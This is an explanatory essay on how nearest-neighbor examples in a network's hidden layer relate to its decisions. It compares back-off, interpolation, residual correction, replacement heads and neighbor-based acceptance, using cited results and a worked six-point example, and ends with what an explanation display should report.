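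No comparable test of hidden-layer neighbors seems to exist. In *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners* (2022), people used examples to estimate a black-box model's output, but the model rated how similar sentences were rather than classifying them. Glasgow and colleagues' study is closer, but people predicted the network's success on the same image rather than on related ones.

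A high agreement rate wouldn't guarantee a good score. If the head predicts "fox" and all ten neighbors are foxes, their labels give the observer no new information. They don't show how far the picture is from the boundary, or which change would move it across. A mixed set of neighbors might be more useful, because it at least suggests which other class is plausible.

The content of the neighbors can help explain a decision more than their labels can. A reader could use the color words in Rajani and colleagues' example, or the ball in Papernot and McDaniel's, to guess a change to the input that might alter the decision. But neighbors can share other features that would lead to wrong guesses, and two examples don't show how often guesses made this way are right.

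A proper test would show some observers the nearest neighbors and others random training examples from the predicted class. Without that comparison, the neighbors might seem helpful only because they show what the class looks like. The related inputs should also include many for which the softmax decision changes. Otherwise, observers could do well by repeating the original decision, leaving the neighbors little room to help.

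## Systems in which the neighbors share in the decision

If the neighbors help compute the output, displaying them shows part of the calculation. The size of that part depends on how the system combines the neighbors with the softmax head, and in some systems it varies by input.

In the six-point example, the softmax head puts the disputed input in class A with a probability of 0.55, or 0.88 if we multiply the head's weights by ten. The input's three nearest neighbors all belong to class B.

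### Backing off to the vote

Rajani and colleagues keep the softmax decision when its probability is above a threshold $\tau$ and use the neighbor vote otherwise:

$$y = \begin{cases} \arg\max_c\, p_{softmax}(c) & \text{if } \max_c\, p_{softmax}(c) > \tau \\ \arg\max_c\, p_{kNN}(c) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here, $p_{kNN}(c)$ is class $c$'s share of the vote, with closer neighbors counting more. Rajani and colleagues used validation data to choose a separate threshold for each model and dataset. The table shows the thresholds and the test accuracy (in percent) without and with back-off. ANLI consists of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool a model.

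| Dataset | BERT: threshold | BERT: accuracy | RoBERTa: threshold | RoBERTa: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, original pairs | 0.74 | 75.7 → 75.8 | 0.55 | 82.8 → 82.8 |
| SNLI with edited pairs | 0.53 | 70.5 → 71.0 | 0.40 | 76.8 → 77.3 |
| ANLI | 0.95 | 47.2 → 48.5 | 0.96 | 44.4 → 47.9 |
| HANS | 0.84 | 52.4 → 52.4 | 0.62 | 59.3 → 59.6 |

The only large gain was RoBERTa's on ANLI, where back-off added 112 correct answers on 3,200 test pairs, so it must have changed at least 3.5% of the outputs. Back-off changes an output only if the softmax probability is at or below the threshold and the vote picks a different class. Rajani and colleagues don't report how many decisions the vote made in total. With three classes, the highest probability is always at least one third, so a threshold of 0.40 leaves nearly every decision to the softmax head, while a threshold of 0.96 could leave most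 of them to the vote.

Back-off can change a network's decisions without changing its overall accuracy. On the HANS pairs whose second sentence doesn't follow from the first, back-off raised BERT's accuracy from 24.0% to 26.9%, averaged over three types of pair. HANS has about as many pairs whose second sentence does follow. Overall accuracy stayed at 52.4%, so BERT must have lost about as many correct answers on those pairs as it gained on the others.

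With a threshold of 0.74, the system in the six-point example outputs B when the softmax probability is 0.55. The three neighbors then determine the class, although a full explanation would add that the head's low probability triggered the vote. When the probability is 0.88, the system outputs A and may display the same three B neighbors beside it, even though they did not affect the output. Only the head's confidence differs between the two cases, so anyone who retrains or recalibrates the head should also choose a new threshold.

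### Mixing the vote with the softmax probabilities

Interpolation uses both classifiers for every input. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, applied it to language models, whose classes are the possible next tokens. They ran a trained model over a large text and stored its representation at each position, together with the token that came next. To predict a new token, their system retrieves the 1,024 nearest stored representations. The tokens stored with them then vote, with weights that shrink exponentially with squared distance. The final probability of token $y$ is

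$$p(y) = \lambda\,p_{kNN}(y) + (1-\lambda)\,p_{LM}(y)$$

where $p_{LM}$ is the language model's softmax output and $\lambda$ is the weight of the vote. The best $\lambda$ was 0.25 when the stored text was the model's own training data, and 0.65 when they used stored books to adapt a model trained on Wikipedia. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities. It fell from 18.65 to 16.12 on Wikipedia text and from 34.84 to 20.47 on books. A model trained on books reached 11.89 without neighbors.

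Suppose the softmax head favors class $a$ and the vote is unanimous for class $c$. The output switches to $c$ when

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} > p_a - p_c$$

where $p_a$ and $p_c$ are the softmax probabilities. In the six-point example, the gap between the probabilities is 0.10 when A has 0.55 and 0.76 when A has 0.88. The output therefore turns to B once $\lambda$ passes about 0.09 in the first case and 0.43 in the second. If $\lambda$ is above 0.5, a unanimous vote always wins.

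The neighbors account for part of an interpolated output, and we can calculate how much. With $\lambda = 0.25$ and a softmax probability of 0.55 for A, B wins by 0.175, because the vote adds 0.25 to B's lead and the softmax head subtracts 0.075. With a probability of 0.88 for A, A wins by 0.32, even though the vote reduces its lead by 0.25.

Neighbors can also contribute very unevenly to the vote. In one of Khandelwal and colleagues' examples, several retrieved passages contained the same three words as the input, but one passage received almost all the weight. *Memory Decoder* (2025) found that with GPT-2-Large, the neighbor vote gave its top token 93.48% of the probability on average. A reader shown ten neighbors without their weights would see ten comparable pieces of evidence where there may be only one. The weight of the whole vote can vary too. *You can't pick your neighbors, or can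 you?* (2022) sets $\lambda$ separately for each prediction according to how relevant the retrieved passages seem, which lowered perplexity by nearly 4% compared with a fixed $\lambda$.

### Where interpolation helps

Khandelwal and colleagues found many rare patterns, such as names and facts, among the predictions that the neighbor vote greatly improved, and concluded that neighbors are especially helpful in unusual cases. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) tested this conclusion on a larger scale in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* and found the opposite for rare tokens.

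Interpolation raises a token's probability only if the vote gives it a higher probability than the language model does. Nishida and colleagues compared these probabilities for GPT2-XL. For tokens that appeared fewer than about 100,000 times in the stored text, the vote's average probability was lower than the model's, and the gap was widest for tokens that appeared fewer than 1,000 times. The search usually failed to retrieve the correct token when it was rare, and a token missing from the neighbors gets no votes. Perplexity still improved from 17.30 to 15.68, so the gain came mainly from common tokens. Changing the number of neighbors didn't remove the disadvantage for rare tokens.

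Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, added neighbors to three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They conclude that interpolation helps with tasks such as classifying a text's sentiment or topic, but the results were uneven. With Llama-3-8B and a store of Wikipedia articles, news and reviews, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 71.4% on one dataset of sentence pairs and fell from 70.8% to 61.4% on another. Judging by its scores, the first dataset appears to have 56 test examples, which would make the increase four more correct answers.

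Interpolation mostly lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. When Geng and colleagues made sure that the correct answer was always among the neighbors, accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, rose from 25.1% to 49.9%. The system still got half the questions wrong, so a helpful neighbor can be present without determining the output. *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) found that lower perplexity didn't lead to better long texts, and that interpolation could make them worse.

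*Memory Decoder* and *MLP Memory* (2025) avoid searching for neighbors by training a network to imitate the neighbor vote and mixing its output with the language model's. These systems therefore have no retrieved neighbors to display. A developer could run a separate search to find some, but those neighbors would explain the vote that the network was trained to imitate, not the system's output.

Interpolation also works for ordinary classifiers. *Label Distribution Learning-Enhanced Dual-KNN for Text Classification* (2025) mixes a text classifier's prediction with two neighbor votes, one based on text representations and one on predicted class probabilities. The vote based on probabilities will mostly repeat the softmax decision, as in any search after the softmax layer, so a display should show the two sets of neighbors separately.

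### Correcting what the network missed

In *ResMem*, the neighbors contribute the network's errors instead of their labels. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ResMem*, first compute a residual for each training example:

$$r_i = \text{onehot}(y_i) - p(x_i)$$

Here, $\text{onehot}(y_i)$ is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $p(x_i)$ is the network's list of class probabilities. For a new input, the system averages the residuals of the input's nearest neighbors, giving closer ones more weight, and adds the result to the softmax probabilities. It then predicts the class with the highest total. The totals aren't probabilities, since some can be negative or greater than 1.

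A neighbor's label is a poor predictor of its effect in this system. A fox in the training set that the network already gives a 98% probability of being a fox can add at most 0.02 to the "fox" score, while one that the network gives 30% can add up to 0.70. The same factor, one minus the probability of the correct class, appears in Yeh and colleagues' representer values. If the network fits its training data perfectly, this factor is zero for every training example, so the neighbors have no effect.

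In the six-point example, the original head gives each of the three B neighbors a probability of 0.73 for B, so each has a residual of 0.27 for B and −0.27 for A. Adding their average residual to the input's scores changes them from 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B to 0.28 and 0.72, and the output becomes B. With the weights multiplied by ten, the head classifies the same three neighbors with near certainty, so their residuals shrink to less than 0.0001 and the output remains A.

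Yang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100 with a very small network, using 53 neighbors. Average accuracy over five runs rose from 56.5% to 59%. In the run they analyzed, the correction changed 5.89% of test decisions from wrong to right and 2.70% from right to wrong. Many of the corrected mistakes were near misses, such as a rose that the network had classified as a poppy. The neighbors explain the adjustment in these cases, but the softmax head had already narrowed the choice to flowers.

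### Replacing the softmax head

If the neighbors alone decide, the display and the output come from the same classifier. *Improving Trust in Deep Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors* describes such a system, which Lee, Clarke and colleagues built at NASA for a drone that follows forest trails. A network learns to classify whether the drone points left of the trail, along it or right of it. Then a vote among three neighbors in the last hidden layer replaces the softmax head.

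Card and colleagues train the network and a neighbor-based classifier together, as do Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025) in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*. Their NN-kNN model learns a radius and a weight for each training example. Examples whose radius includes the input add to the score of their class. In *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024) leave a pretrained encoder unchanged and classify images by a vote among stored examples.

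The table compares the accuracy of these neighbor classifiers with that of a softmax or linear head, in percent.

| System | Test data | Softmax or linear head | Neighbor classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Forest trails | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| Card and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 89.8 | 89.7 |
| Card and colleagues | Covertype (forest types, tabular) | 77.4 | 76.0 |
| Ye and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
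| Ye and colleagues | SVHN | 87.5 | 86.7 |
| Geirhos and colleagues | ImageNet | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| Geirhos and colleagues | ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be hard) | 71.3 | 58.8 |
| Geirhos and colleagues | ImageNet-Sketch | 59.3 | 61.5 |

Replacing the head reduced performance only a little when the network had learned the task, and more when the encoder was pretrained and fixed. The systems differ in too many other ways to be sure that this explains the gap. Ye and colleagues' networks are also much weaker than a modern image classifier, so their results don't show how much performance a strong one would lose. Training also takes longer, by about 50% for each pass through the data in Card and colleagues' experiments.

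Lee and colleagues found a flaw in their experiment by looking at the displayed neighbors. Their first tests gave almost perfect accuracy because the images came from video, and nearly every test image had an almost identical frame in the training set. They then separated the training and test frames in time, which gave the accuracies in the table.

They also concluded that a unanimous vote is not a reliable sign of a correct decision, because 261 of the 531 errors had unanimous votes. But their counts show that unanimity is informative, since unanimous votes were right 94% of the time, compared with 58% for divided ones.

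Card and colleagues measured how often the ten nearest examples pointed to the same class as the vote of the whole training set. The two agreed for 98% of inputs on CIFAR-10, but only 85% on a set of programming questions and 77% on Covertype. Ye and colleagues' model correctly classified the sentence "I loved looking at this movie" as positive, although the two most active training examples belonged to other classes, "very positive" and "negative". The positive class must have won through the combined weight of less active examples.

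With a replacement head, researchers can easily test whether a neighbor mattered by deleting it from the store and repeating the vote without retraining, although the encoder may still have learned from it. Geirhos and colleagues use this flexibility to reduce the weight of stored images that often contribute to wrong decisions. In one case, the five nearest images had four different labels, and reducing the weight of the nearest two corrected the output.

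Geirhos and colleagues also gave the 50 nearest images and their labels to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and let it choose the class. Accuracy on ImageNet rose to 88.5%, compared with 69.6% when Gemini was given only the input image. The neighbors clearly affected Gemini's answers overall, but no fixed rule connects them to a particular answer. To learn whether they determined one decision, a researcher would have to change or remove them and run Gemini again.

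### Neighbors that decide whether to accept the output

The neighbors can also affect how much a system trusts a decision without changing the class. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, trains a small additional network with its own linear head on a language model's hidden states. The probability of class $i$ is

$$\frac{(2+q)^{\,d\,z_i}}{\sum_{c}(2+q)^{\,d\,z_c}}$$

where $z_i$ is the class's logit. To find $q$, the system goes through the training examples from nearest to farthest. It counts those for which both the label and the network's prediction match the class predicted for the input, and stops at the first that fails. The value of $d$ falls from 1 toward 0 as the nearest example gets farther away, relative to the distances for held-out data. More matching neighbors make the probabilities more extreme, and distant ones make them more even.

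Unless $d$ is 0, the class with the largest logit still wins, so the neighbors can explain why the system accepted or rejected the head's choice, but not why the head made it. The system rejects any input with $q = 0$. In the six-point example, the nearest neighbor belongs to B while the head chooses A, so $q$ is 0 and the system rejects the decision whether the softmax probability was 0.55 or 0.88.

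### What a display should report

Systems with the same three B neighbors can output A, B or no class. The table shows the result for each arrangement and what a person needs to know to interpret it.

| Arrangement | Output at 0.55 | Output at 0.88 | What to report besides the neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax head decides, neighbors shown beside it | A | A | That the neighbors had no effect |
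| Back-off, threshold 0.74 | B | A | The softmax probability, the threshold and which rule decided |
| Interpolation, $\lambda = 0.25$ | B | A | The $\lambda$ used and how much each classifier added to the winner's lead |
| Residual correction | B | A | The scores before and after, and each neighbor's correction |
| Replacement by a vote | B | B | Each neighbor's weight and the share of the total weight shown |
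| Acceptance or rejection | Rejected | Rejected | The head's choice, the number of matching neighbors and their distance |

Every display should also give the full vote, including neighbors from classes the system did not choose. For the back-off system at a softmax probability of 0.88, the display could read: "The decision is A, from the softmax head (probability 0.88, threshold 0.74). All 3 nearest examples are B, but they were not used."

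The agreement rate on similar inputs shows how unusual a disagreement is. A developer can measure it by collecting held-out inputs with the same softmax decision and a similar probability, then counting how often the neighbor vote matched that decision. A disagreement is rare and deserves attention if the two agreed on 99% of those inputs, but is routine if they agreed on 70%. The sample has to be reasonably large, since the margin of error around 70% is about 6 percentage points with 200 inputs and 20 points with 20.

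When a neighbor vote replaces the softmax head, there is no softmax decision to compare it with. Card and colleagues measured how often the neighbors shown on screen indicate the same class as the full vote, which is the useful figure in this case.

Some systems already report part of this information. Lee and colleagues show all three voters with their labels and distances, and mark in red those that disagree with the output. Ye and colleagues show how active each example was, and *GraphNNK* gives each neighbor's weight. None of these systems appears to show an agreement rate for similar inputs.
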